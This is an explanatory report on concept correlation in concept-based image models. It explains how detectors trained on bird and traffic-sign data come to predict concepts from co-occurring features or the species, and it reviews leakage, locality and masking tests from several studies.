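# Concept Correlation in Concept-Based Image Models: When a Concept Is Predicted from the Features That Accompany It

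## What is a concept-based image model, and when has it learned a concept?

A concept-based image model is a neural network that first predicts human-readable attributes of an image, called concepts, and then uses those predictions to classify the image. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained the concept-predicting part of such a model on photographs of birds. When they erased the bill from one photograph, the model still predicted a black bill with high confidence, so it must have based that prediction on something else in the image.

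That is a problem because people build these models to read and correct the intermediate attributes. If the output named "black bill" actually tracks head shape or species, a person who reads it will misunderstand how the model reached its answer. The attributes of real objects tend to occur together, so a network can often predict one correctly from another.

### The bottleneck and how to train it

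The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which took its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Researchers had already applied the same idea to faces and animals by 2009, in attribute-based models, but end-to-end networks, which predict the class directly from pixels, soon became more accurate.

Each training example consists of an image x, a list c of k concept labels (1 for present, 0 for absent), and a class y. The concept detector g maps the image to k predicted concept values, and the label predictor f maps those values to a class. The whole model is f(g(x)). The layer of k values is a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the image. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, g is a large image network pretrained on general photographs, and f is a single linear layer. To convert an existing network into this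 kind of model, one only has to resize a layer to k units and add a loss that ties each unit to one concept.

Training uses two losses. The concept loss compares each predicted concept with its label, usually by binary cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it is. The task loss compares the predicted class with the true class. Neither loss has a term for which part of the image the detector uses.

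Koh and colleagues described three ways to combine the two losses. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f with the true concept labels as input, so f first receives g's imperfect output at test time. Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f with g's output as input. Joint training fits g and f together by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. The joint model approaches an ordinary classifier as λ shrinks towards zero and the sequential model as λ grows. The table gives the error rates that Koh and colleagues measured on CUB, a collection of bird photographs described below.

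| Training scheme | What the label predictor learns from | Does the task loss shape the detector? | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | No | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Detector outputs | No | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Detector outputs | Yes | 19.9% | 3.1% |

A comparable network with no concept labels had a species error of 17.5%. The joint model closes most of the gap because training can adjust the concept values in any way that improves classification.

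In return for that small loss of accuracy, the design is meant to let a person look at the k values and see which attributes led to the class. It is also meant to allow intervention, in which a person corrects a concept value and the label predictor runs again. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by copying the correct values from the dataset. On knee x-rays, where the model uses ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs to predict a four-level grade of arthritis, correcting two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected whole groups of concepts at a time, such as all those for wing colour. Accuracy also rose substantially, but a large gain required correcting several groups.

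Both promises depend on the predicted concepts aligning with the real ones. Koh and colleagues wrote that a model with perfect concept accuracy "across all possible inputs" would have this alignment, and that one can estimate it from accuracy on held-out images. They added in a footnote that the held-out images may be skewed so that a model that has learned spurious correlations still scores well. Much of the later research on concept correlation examines this problem.

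### Birds, traffic signs and where their labels come from

Most of the evidence comes from two real datasets. The one with more classes is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. According to the dataset's page at Caltech, every photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, the locations of 15 body parts and a box around the bird. A standard CBM trains only on the attributes, so its labels record that a bird's bill is black but not where the bill is, even though CUB includes that location. Most datasets don't include locations, because labeling whether something is present takes far less work than labeling where it is.

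The raw attributes are noisy. One crowdworker, not a birding expert, labelled each picture, and some workers called a belly red where others called it "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures are labelled "black wings", every crow picture gets that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. That left 112 attributes, which Heidemann and colleagues also used.

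Labels like these, which are assigned once per class and copied to every image in it, are called class-level labels. They remove much of the random error but introduce another kind of error. A crow photographed with its wings out of view still has the label "black wings", and in species where females or young birds look different, those birds are labelled with the majority's plumage. Koh and colleagues called the approximation mostly true and named these exceptions. The next section covers later measurements of how reliable the labels are for single photographs. After the vote, the species determines all 112 concept labels, so a network that could recognise the species could predict every label correctly without any more information from the image. The knee x-rays differ because radiologists labelled each image separately, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

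The second dataset is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has about 50,000 images in 43 classes of sign. It has no concept labels, so Heidemann and colleagues defined 43 concepts (the match with the number of classes is a coincidence), covering colours, shapes, numerals and symbols, and assigned them to the classes by hand. These too are class-level labels. They are more reliable than the bird labels because regulation makes every stop sign octagonal, whereas plumage can vary within a species. However, the label for the word on a stop sign stays the same even in an image where a branch covers the word.

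### Concept correlation

Concept correlation is the tendency of two concept labels to occur together in a dataset. The usual measure is the Pearson coefficient r of the two columns of ones and zeros. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of images that have each concept, and p₁₂ is the share that has both, then

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The numerator is how often the two concepts appear together minus how often they would appear together by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the pictures show a blue forehead, 10% show a blue crown, and 9% show both. By chance, 1% would show both, so r is 0.08 / 0.09, or about 0.89.

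Blue forehead and blue crown are one of the most strongly correlated pairs that Heidemann and colleagues found in CUB. The two parts are next to each other, and a bird that is blue on one is usually blue on the other. Other pairs are negatively correlated, for example small size (5 to 9 inches) and medium size (9 to 16 inches), which exclude each other. Their r would be −1 only if every picture showed exactly one of the two, but CUB also contains birds that are neither small nor medium. In GTSRB, the octagonal shape and the word "stop" always have the same label because both occur only on the stop sign, while a white face and a red border occur together on several signs.

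Strong correlation between two concepts is uncommon but not rare. Heidemann and colleagues plotted results for 5,095 concept pairs in CUB, of which 4,011 had a correlation coefficient between −0.2 and 0.2 and 119 had one above 0.6. These figures understate how predictable the concepts are because, as Heidemann and colleagues pointed out, a pairwise coefficient misses cases where several weakly correlated concepts together predict another.

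The coefficient describes only the labels of a dataset, so it does not depend on the model. A high value means that the dataset has few images on which confusing the two concepts would cause an error. It does not show that a given detector has confused them.

### Having learned the concept

A detector has learned a concept if its output changes when only the concept changes, and stays the same when only other features change. For example, the output for "black bill" should fall if we edit an image to make the bill yellow, but it should not change if we leave the bill alone and change the wings, the background or the species. A detector that fails either test depends to some degree on a proxy, which is a feature it uses in place of the concept it is named after.

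Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) formalized the second half in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* For each concept and image, they define a local region as the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. For "has apple" in a picture of a fruit bowl, this is the patch of pixels showing the apple. A detector respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect its output. They require this for the sake of explanation rather than accuracy. If the bowl drives the output for "red fruit", that output explains nothing about red fruit, however often it is correct.

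Locality alone is not enough, because a detector that answered "absent" for every image would satisfy it. The output must also change when the concept does. Locality also doesn't apply to concepts without a location. If judging a concept requires the whole image, nothing lies outside its local region, and Raman and colleagues exclude such global concepts for that reason. A bird's size is arguably one of them, since it can be judged from a photograph, if at all, through proportions and surroundings. For such concepts, it is much harder to distinguish evidence from a proxy than it is for the colour of a bill.

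Testing a concept with "everything else fixed" may also require pictures that the dataset doesn't contain. If two concepts have a correlation of exactly 1, a detector of the first and a detector of the second give the same answers on every labelled image, and only an unusual or edited picture can distinguish the two detectors. Accuracy on held-out photographs from the same dataset can therefore differ from accuracy across all possible inputs, on which Koh and colleagues based the value of interventions.

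### Proxies and leakage

Researchers have studied a related fault in CBMs, called leakage, more than concept correlation, and the two are easy to confuse. Leakage occurs when the concept predictions carry information about the final class beyond what the concepts themselves mean. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses this using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. There is leakage when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning that the predicted value of concept i, Ĉᵢ, reveals more about the class Y than the concept's true label, Cᵢ, does.

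Joint training can encourage a model to put information besides the concept into the concept's predicted value. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on knee x-rays with a single concept in the bottleneck, one model for each of ten concepts. Predictors given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, lower than the true value alone allows, so their predicted value must have carried other information. Independently trained models had errors close to those of the predictors given the true values.

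The other common source is the use of soft concept values, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, instead of hard values rounded to 0 or 1. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen without any loss of concept accuracy. Its toy task has two concepts, and the class is 1 if either is present. A soft, jointly trained model and a hard, independently trained one classify the first concept about equally well at a threshold of 0.5. But the soft model's exact value for the first concept also varies with the second concept and with the class, and the label predictor can use this variation.

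Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained detectors for "is a four" and "is a five" on handwritten digits, none of which was a four or a five. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even using only the two probabilities. The true labels were all zero, so they would allow only 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%. This setup is extreme, but the mechanism is general. A probability reflects how far an image lies from the detector's decision boundary, and that distance carries information about much besides the concept. Parisini and colleagues regard hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even hard values can carry unexpected information when there are enough of them.

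Proxy use is a different matter because it concerns how the detector reads the image, before any label predictor comes into play. A hard, independently trained detector for bill colour can still go by the head. Margeloiu and colleagues saw signs of this when they drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for wing pattern covered the entire bird, and the maps for leg colour missed the leg, in the independent model as well as in the joint one. (They doubted whether existing saliency methods suit the purpose, so the maps are suggestive at best.)

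Both Espinosa Zarlenga and Parisini and their colleagues recognise an "interconcept" form of leakage that resembles proxy use. It occurs when the prediction for one concept carries more information about another concept than the first concept's true label does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). This criterion can miss the worst case of proxy use. If two concepts always occur together, the true label of one already gives full information about the other, and no detector's prediction can give more. The measured leakage is therefore zero even for a detector that relies entirely on the wrong concept.

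So the dispute over leakage does not settle the question of proxies. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and even necessary when the list of concepts is too short to determine the class. He does not extend this defence to detectors or predictors that exploit spurious correlations, which he treats as a legitimate worry about deep networks in general. Heidemann and colleagues separated the two issues by training concept detectors alone, with no label predictor and no task loss. The output for the missing bill therefore stayed high because of what the detectors had learned from the photographs and the concept labels, although class-level concept labels already contain a good deal of information about the species.

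## Why would a model learn a co-occurring feature instead of the concept?

Training adjusts a concept detector until its outputs match the concept labels. Any image feature that helps predict the labels lowers the loss, whether or not the label names that feature. If another feature nearly always accompanies the concept, a detector that relies on that feature can reach a loss almost as low as one that relies on the concept, and may reach it sooner.

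### What the loss measures

For one image and one concept, the binary cross-entropy is

loss = −[c · ln ĉ + (1 − c) · ln(1 − ĉ)],

where c is the label, 0 or 1, and ĉ is the detector's output, a probability. The image itself does not appear in the formula. It affects the loss only through ĉ, so two detectors that give the same outputs on the training images have the same loss, even if one responds to the bill and the other to the head.

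The loss also determines which images can correct a detector. Its derivative with respect to the detector's raw score, the number that a sigmoid function turns into ĉ, is ĉ − c. When the output is close to the label, the derivative is close to zero, so the image has almost no effect on training. Suppose a detector outputs 0.99 for "black bill" because the bird has a black head. Only an independent sample, such as a black-headed bird with a yellow bill, will correct it, because the output for a black-headed bird with a black bill is already close to the label.

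Farhadi, Endres and colleagues described this problem in attribute recognition long before CBMs took their present form. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009), they warned that a "wheel" classifier trained on cars, motorbikes, buses and trains might learn "metallic" instead, because metal surrounds every wheel in such pictures, and would then fail on a wooden carriage. The "wheel" and "metallic" labels had a correlation of 0.71 in their training data and 0.17 in a second set with other kinds of object. On that second set, the outputs of the two classifiers still had a correlation of 0.56. This fell to 0.28 when they restricted each classifier to image features that worked within a class, such as those separating cars with visible wheels from cars without. They thought the behaviour "not necessarily undesirable", but a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on what the attribute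 means.

A standard classifier can learn any direction in the space of image features that separates the positive training examples from the negative ones, and there are usually many such directions. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, gave the example of a classifier for "furry" that learns "brown" instead. They argued that attributes are more prone to this than objects are, because "brown", "round" and "shiny" can all describe the same pixels, whereas each pixel normally belongs to one object.

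### How accurate a copy can be

A detector for concept A could instead detect concept B perfectly and report the result as A. It would be right on the dependent samples, where both concepts are present or both are absent, and wrong on the independent samples, where only one is present. Its accuracy would therefore equal the share of dependent samples in the data.

If each concept is present in half of the images, then p₁ = p₂ = 1/2, and the Pearson coefficient simplifies to

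r = (p₁₂ − 1/4) / (1/4) = 4p₁₂ − 1.

The share of images with both concepts is therefore p₁₂ = (1 + r)/4. The share with neither is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + p₁₂, which is also p₁₂. Adding the two gives

accuracy of the copy = 2p₁₂ = (1 + r)/2.

The table shows this for a few values of r. The last column gives the lowest average cross-entropy a copying detector can reach. It reaches this minimum when its confidence equals its accuracy, for instance by outputting 0.945 when B is present and 0.055 when B is absent. A detector of A itself could reduce the loss to zero.

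| Correlation r | Accuracy of the copy | Independent samples per 10,000 images | Lowest loss of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,000 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2,500 | 0.56 |
| 0.89 | 94.5% | 550 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Copying B is no better than tossing a coin at r = 0, but at r = 0.89 it removes more than two thirds of the loss without any information from A. Strong negative correlations work equally well, because the detector can report the opposite of B and be right in (1 − r)/2 of cases. For example, in a collection of mostly small and medium birds, a detector can predict "small" fairly well by checking that a bird is not medium-sized.

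Most bird attributes are present in far fewer than half of the images, which makes plain accuracy misleading. In the invented example, blue foreheads and blue crowns are each present in 10% of the pictures, and both are present in 9%. Neither is present in 89%, so the copy is right on 98% of the pictures, but a detector that always answered "absent" would be right on 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on pictures with the concept and the accuracy on pictures without it. The copy is right on 90% of the pictures with blue foreheads and 98.9% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 94.4%. This is again (1 + r)/2, and the formula holds for balanced accuracy whenever the two concepts are equally common.

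### What tips the choice

When the correlation between a concept and a co-occurring feature is below 1, the concept still predicts its own label better than the feature does. With unlimited data and training time, minimising the loss should therefore favour the concept. Actual training has limited data and time, so it matters which of the two the network learns first and how much learning the other would still reduce the loss.

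A very small detector illustrates this. Its raw score is a weighted sum of two features. The first is +1 when A is present and −1 when A is absent, and the second encodes B in the same way. Both weights start at zero, so every output starts at 0.5. On balanced data, the average gradient then raises the weight on A with a strength of 0.5 and the weight on B with a strength of 0.5 × r, which is 0.445 when r is 0.89, so the two weights grow at nearly the same rate.

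If B is easier to see, so that its feature takes the values +2 and −2, the gradient on its weight doubles. Each unit of weight also counts double in the score, so B's contribution grows four times as fast. For a while, the detector of A mostly detects B. Once it predicts A as well as it can from B alone, the gradient on A's weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.1, and half of what remains comes from the 5.5% of images where A and B differ.

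A deep network has a harder task than this because it has no ready-made feature for A. It has to build one from pixels, which may take many images if the concept is small or subtle. Heidemann and colleagues suggested that this explains why, in generated pictures of solid shapes, detectors for a torus kept working under correlations that caused detectors for an icosphere, a ball made of flat faces, to fail. The torus has a more distinctive shape and is probably easier to learn.

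The number of independent samples matters as well as their share of the dataset. At r = 0.89, a balanced set of 10,000 images contains 550 independent samples, while a balanced set of 2,000 contains only 110, which may be too few to learn a difficult shape from. Heidemann and colleagues offered this explanation when they found that weaker correlations were enough to harm a detector trained on less data. A large network may also memorise a hundred independent samples individually, which lowers the loss on them without giving the network a feature that works on new images.

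### Several concepts together

A detector can also rely on a combination of several concepts, none of which would be a good substitute alone. Heidemann and colleagues suspected something similar in detectors for the numerals 1 and 2 on traffic signs, whose behaviour did not fit the correlation of 0.64 between the two numerals. They thought other concepts, or features outside their list, might be involved.

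Raman and colleagues gave a bound on how well such a combination can work. Suppose that a model already predicts some concepts perfectly and that concept j is not one of them. Call it a clue when a known concept i has a certain value v that points to a value q of concept j. (Raman and colleagues write r for this value; v avoids a clash with the correlation coefficient.) Their Theorem 6.1 requires s different clues, each of which meets two conditions:

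- P(cⱼ = q | cᵢ = v) ≥ 1 − α, so that when the clue is present, it is wrong about concept j in at most a share α of cases.
- P(cᵢ = v) ≥ β, so that the clue is present in at least a share β of all images.

The theorem then states that some detector of concept j has an error

ε ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

while using only the known concepts. It never needs any evidence of concept j itself.

The proof constructs a detector that checks the clues in order, stops at the first one present, and outputs the answer that clue indicates. If no clue is present, it outputs "absent". The term α covers the cases where that clue indicates the wrong answer, and (1 − β)ˢ covers the images with no clues.

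Suppose that five known concepts are each present in half of the images, and that when any one of them is present, the bird has a yellow belly at least 95% of the time. Then α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5, and the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 0.08. With only one such concept, the bound would be 0.55, which is useless.

That improvement depends on the clues occurring independently of one another, an assumption that the theorem does not state. The proof needs it because it multiplies the chances that each clue is absent to find the chance that all of them are. Suppose the five clues always occur together. They then give no more information than one clue, and half of the images have none of them. If half of the birds in those images have yellow bellies, any guess about belly color is wrong half of the time. The lowest error any detector could reach from these clues is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 =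 0.275, more than three times the supposed maximum.

The proof also assumes that a clue is as reliable on images where the earlier clues are absent as it is overall. This can fail even if the five clues are independent of one another, because their mistakes could all occur on images where only one clue is present. The procedure in the proof could then be wrong on almost 16% of images instead of 8%, although a different rule might do better on the same data.

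Bird attributes are unlikely to meet these conditions. The most correlated pairs in CUB include yellow underparts with yellow belly, yellow breast with yellow belly, and yellow belly with yellow as the bird's main colour. These attributes give much the same information, so the theorem does not show that a long list of correlated concepts makes the next one predictable to within a few per cent. Concepts that carry separate information can still jointly predict another, but how well they do so has to be measured on the data.

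A single clue is enough when it closely matches the concept. If concepts A and B each appear in half the images and have a correlation of 0.89, predicting A from B is correct 94.5% of the time, whether B is present or absent. The 5.5% error rate requires no assumption about independence. With one clue or several, the calculation shows only that a detector can do well without access to the concept. Whether training produces such a detector depends on the considerations above, mainly on how easy each feature is to learn.

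### Recognising the class and recalling its attributes

For bird concepts, the species is the most complete substitute, because it determines all 112 labels after the majority vote. A network can recognise the species from any features that distinguish it and then output that species' attributes.

Recognizing the species helps the network more than copying a single concept does. Some birds have a blue crown but no blue forehead, and training on these exceptions at least slightly penalizes a detector that confuses the two. There are no such exceptions for species, because all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. CUB's 200 species supply at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts, and the network only has to tell those combinations apart. Farhadi and colleagues weakened the link between wheels and metal by comparing cars with and without visible wheels, but the labels rule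 out a similar comparison within a species. If crows have the label "black wings", every crow in the training data has it.

Training the detector independently of the label predictor does not prevent this. The detector never receives a species name, but its labels vary only when the species does, so features that separate species help it predict every concept. Each knee x-ray, by contrast, has its own labels, so a model that predicted the typical findings for each grade of arthritis would be wrong about many knees, and training would penalize those errors.

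Class-level labels can penalise a detector for relying on the right part of the image. If a crow's wings are out of view, a detector that checked for black wings and gave a low output would incur a high loss, while one that recognised the crow would incur almost none. Raman and colleagues suggested that one reason detectors of tail colour might use the chest is that the tail is sometimes hidden.

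Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) found that, for 17 attributes, crowdworkers' labels for individual CUB photographs agreed with the class-level labels in only 57.5% of cases. They were comparing the quality of CUB's labels with that of *SUB*, their collection of generated bird pictures, each with one attribute that its species does not normally have. The 17 attributes are those that appear both in SUB and in the usual list of 112.

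That figure appears to count only photographs of species that have the attribute according to the vote. When Bader and colleagues also counted absent attributes, agreement was 79.4% for the attributes used in SUB and 82.5% for all 112. The higher agreement is plausible because any bird lacks far more of the listed attributes than it has, and most of those absences are easy to agree on. The earlier, lower figure matters more for the mechanism described here because it covers the cases in which the class-level label marks an attribute as present.

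It does not follow that 42.5% of those class-level labels are wrong, because the figure mixes the crowdworkers' mistakes with real differences between photographs.

The trained detectors of Koh and colleagues disagreed with the class-level labels in about 3% of cases, whereas the crowdworkers, who were looking at the photographs, disagreed in 17.5%. Part of the difference could arise because a network trained on many photographs averages out individual workers' errors. But recognizing visible parts more accurately cannot explain correct answers about parts that are not in the picture. Bader and colleagues concluded that the models infer concepts from the class. Their opening example is a generated image of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, for which a CBM still output the standard list of Blue Jay concepts.

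With traffic signs, the network gains less by recognising the class, because the class-level labels are mostly accurate. A detector that detects the octagonal outline and one that recognises the whole stop sign have almost the same loss, so the network learns whichever is easier to learn.

These proxies should respond differently when someone edits a photograph. If a detector of blue foreheads relies on the crown's colour, recolouring the crown should change its output. If it combines many features, no single edit should change its output much. If it identifies the species and outputs the concepts listed for that species, its output should stay the same until the bird no longer resembles its species, and then the outputs for many other concepts should change too. Real detectors may combine these methods, since a network also has to recognise the species from features such as crowns, wings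 and bills.

### Does a proxy require correlation?

The loss favours a proxy only if the proxy predicts the label in the training data, but the proxy need not be one of the listed concepts. If most photographs of a certain kind of bird show it on open water, the water predicts that bird's attributes, yet a table of correlations between the listed concepts will not include the water. A model can therefore learn a proxy even when the listed concepts are only weakly correlated.

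Raman and colleagues also tested detectors on generated pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts were "is a square" and "is a triangle" for each position. The shape in each position was independent of the others, so nothing outside a concept's own region predicted it. The training sets had 256 pictures for one or two shapes and 1,024 for four or eight. The detectors were convolutional networks with three to seven layers, and all reached perfect concept accuracy.

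To test these detectors, Raman and colleagues defined a measure called locality leakage. (Despite the name, it does not concern information about the class, as leakage usually does in this field.) For each concept, they kept the pixels in its local region fixed and let an optimiser change all the other pixels in whatever way altered the output most. In symbols,

locality leakage = (1/k) Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

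where k is the number of concepts and x′ can be any image that matches x inside the local region of concept j. A value of 0 means that nothing outside the region can affect the outputs, and a value of 1 means that such changes can swing every output from one extreme to the other.

The leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for all seven-layer networks. Deeper networks also have more parameters, and each of their final units covers more of the image, so Raman and colleagues ran further tests that held one or the other constant. The seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0, which suggests that depth itself raises the leakage. In fully connected networks, however, extra layers did not consistently raise the leakage, and a single wide layer already reached 0.97.

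These detectors don't meet the strict definition of having learned a concept, because their outputs change when only other features change. Raman and colleagues regard this as evidence that models can ignore locality even in data without shortcuts. It is much weaker evidence that the detectors use proxies, because the optimiser searches for the worst possible image, which they acknowledge may look like nothing in the dataset. When they penalised large changes, they still found slightly altered images with high leakage, but those images also came from a deliberate search.

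Deep networks are sensitive to such searches whether or not they predict concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, attribute this to the very large number of input values. For example, suppose a detector gives each of 10,000 irrelevant pixels a weight of 0.001, some positive and some negative. If every pixel changes by 1 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the raw score typically moves by about 0.1. If an optimiser chooses the direction for each pixel, the effects add up and the score moves by 10, enough to take the output from below 1% to above 99%. The detector does not rely on those pixels in ordinary pictures, and they have no connection with the concept in the training data.

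Results on less extreme images support this reading. In the eight-shape data, Raman and colleagues also compared each detector's outputs on existing images that had the same value for its concept. Once training had covered half of the concept combinations, the largest difference in output averaged only 0.06. They found a similar result when they blanked out parts of the images for a seven-layer model with a locality leakage of 1.000. Blanking out an unrelated concept's region changed a detector's output by 0.052 on average. The change was 0.500 when they blanked out the region of the detector's own concept. This is about what one would expect if the detector depends entirely on that shape, because an empty patch gives no evidence for either a triangle or a square.

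## What do models predict when the concept is hidden or removed?

Researchers use an occlusion test to find out whether a detector uses a certain part of an image. They hide that part, leave the rest unchanged, and run the detector again. If the output for "black bill" comes from the bill, it should fall when the bill is hidden. If it stays high, the rest of the picture was enough to produce it.

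The test works without photographs of unusual birds, which the dataset may lack. It also works when the labels are unreliable, because it compares two outputs of the same detector rather than an output with a label.

### A bird without a bill

In the example that opened this report, Heidemann and colleagues tested three concepts that describe one bird's bill, which were its colour (black), length (shorter than the head) and shape (all-purpose). The model still predicted all three with high confidence after they erased the bill, and two of them with high confidence after they erased the whole head. The body or the background must have been enough to predict those two.

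This example is a single edited photograph, so it shows that a detector can predict a bill that isn't there, but not how often this happens. Because the method requires editing real photographs by hand, Heidemann and colleagues considered it suitable mainly for a first, qualitative look.

Removing an object is much easier when a program generates the pictures, because it can draw the same scene again without the object. For such data, Heidemann and colleagues defined a score called concept removal accuracy:

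concept removal accuracy = (true positives that change to "absent" after removal) / (all true positives).

A true positive is an image in which the detector correctly predicts that a concept is present. Concept removal accuracy is the share of true positives for which the detector predicts "absent" after the concept is removed. If a detector correctly finds the torus in 180 pictures and predicts "absent" for 150 of them after the torus is removed, its concept removal accuracy is 150/180, or 83%. This score was computed for generated pictures of solid shapes. For real images, only a few more edits were made by hand, to the digits on traffic signs.

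The score counts only outputs that cross the threshold, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 registers as no change. It also has no control, so a detector that output "absent" for every altered picture would get a perfect score, even if erasing a patch of sky had the same effect as erasing the torus.

### Hiding one part at a time

Raman and colleagues added a control and ran the test on whole datasets. They hid either the region of the concept in question or the region of some other concept, and measured how far the output moved. Let M(x, j) be the image x after a constant colour has replaced every pixel in the local region of concept j. Then, for one image,

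relevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ |g(M(x, j))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|.

This is the average change in a concept's output when its own region is hidden. For the control, let S(x, j) be the set of concepts whose regions do not overlap with that of concept j. Then

irrelevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/|S(x, j)|) Σᵢ |g(M(x, i))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

where the inner sum runs over the concepts i in S(x, j). This is the average change in a concept's output when an unrelated region is hidden. A detector that has learned its concept should have a high value for relevant masking and a low value for irrelevant masking.

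For the birds, they used the part locations that come with CUB. Each mask was a black disc centred on a part, with a radius of 30% of the image's width. To avoid hiding neighbouring parts, they masked only the pixels closer to that part's centre than to any other part's. The second dataset was Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They picked ten kinds of object at random, such as bowls and spoons, and made the presence of each one a concept. COCO provides the coordinates of a box around every object, so they masked an object by blacking out its box.

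The models tested were an ordinary CBM and two later designs. A Concept Embedding Model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which gives the label predictor more information. It still outputs a probability for each concept for a person to read. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) also uses vectors, but treats each as a random draw from a normal distribution to estimate how uncertain the prediction is. The table gives the average change in output for each model, including on the generated pictures of triangles and squares described in the previous section.

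| Dataset | Model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |

On the bird photographs, it made almost no difference to the CBM which part was missing. Raman and colleagues also measured how much hiding each part changed the predictions for each part. If the detectors looked where they should, hiding a part would most change the predictions for that same part. The results did not show this pattern. For example, hiding the belly changed the predictions for the belly about as much as those for the back and the forehead.

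The CBM did somewhat better on COCO, where hiding the object named by the concept had about one and a half times the effect of hiding another object. One likely reason is that a bowl in a kitchen scene is a weaker clue to the presence of a spoon than the colour of a bird's breast is to the colour of its belly.

Raman and colleagues sometimes describe these numbers as a loss of accuracy, but the formulas measure how far the outputs move, and an output can move a long way without crossing the threshold. The average also includes concepts that are absent from the image. Hiding a black bill gives a detector no reason to raise its output for "yellow bill", so that output should stay near zero. Suppose a bird has 28 of the 112 attributes, and a perfect detector outputs 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If it also outputs 0 whenever the part is hidden, its relevant masking is 28/112, or 0.25. A value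 of 0.113 is therefore not as poor as it looks, and the stronger evidence of a problem is that the control has nearly the same value.

The masks may also have left some evidence in place. The mask for the crown, for instance, stops halfway to the centre of the forehead, so part of the crown can remain visible. Raman and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test on the tail, which they chose because it stands apart from the rest of the bird. They masked every pixel within a given radius, even those closer to another part, and increased the radius from 1% to 30% of the image's width. They looked only at predictions of tail colour and tail shape that had started out at least 75% confident. If a detector relied on the tail, masking it should have moved these predictions towards 50%. Larger masks changed the predictions more, but even the largest did not change them much. In their example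 picture, a black disc covers the tail and the model still predicts the same tail colour. Raman and colleagues suspected that it used the colour of the chest.

### When neither mask has much effect

On CUB, the predictions of the CEM and ProbCBM hardly change whether the hidden part is the one the concept describes or an unrelated one. A small change in the control, where an unrelated part is hidden, is therefore not enough to show that a model detects concepts well, since a detector that ignored the image and always gave the same answer would have a value of 0 in both columns.

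A more plausible explanation is that the model identifies the species and predicts the attributes associated with it. A bird with one part hidden is usually still recognisable, so masking any single part would change such a model's predictions only slightly. The small values in both columns fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Raman and colleagues took a more favourable view, calling the two designs a "potential panacea" for problems with locality and recommending that practitioners use them where possible, though they noted that some problems remained. Part of their case rests on locality leakage, the worst-case measure from the previous section, which was 1.000 for the CBM, 0.724 for the CEM and 0.635 for the ProbCBM on the generated shapes. They also pointed to a larger gap between the two kinds of masking on COCO for the ProbCBM than for the CBM. The gap is larger as a ratio (3 to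 1 against about 1.5 to 1) but smaller as a difference (0.016 against 0.049).

However, the CEM and ProbCBM did worse than the CBM in the masking tests on the shapes. Masking a concept's own region affected the CBM's prediction about ten times as much as masking an unrelated region. For the CEM and ProbCBM, the two effects were nearly equal, even though the shape in one position carries no information about the shape in another. Their lower leakage therefore shows that they are harder to mislead with a deliberately constructed image, but not that their outputs depend on the right part of an ordinary one.

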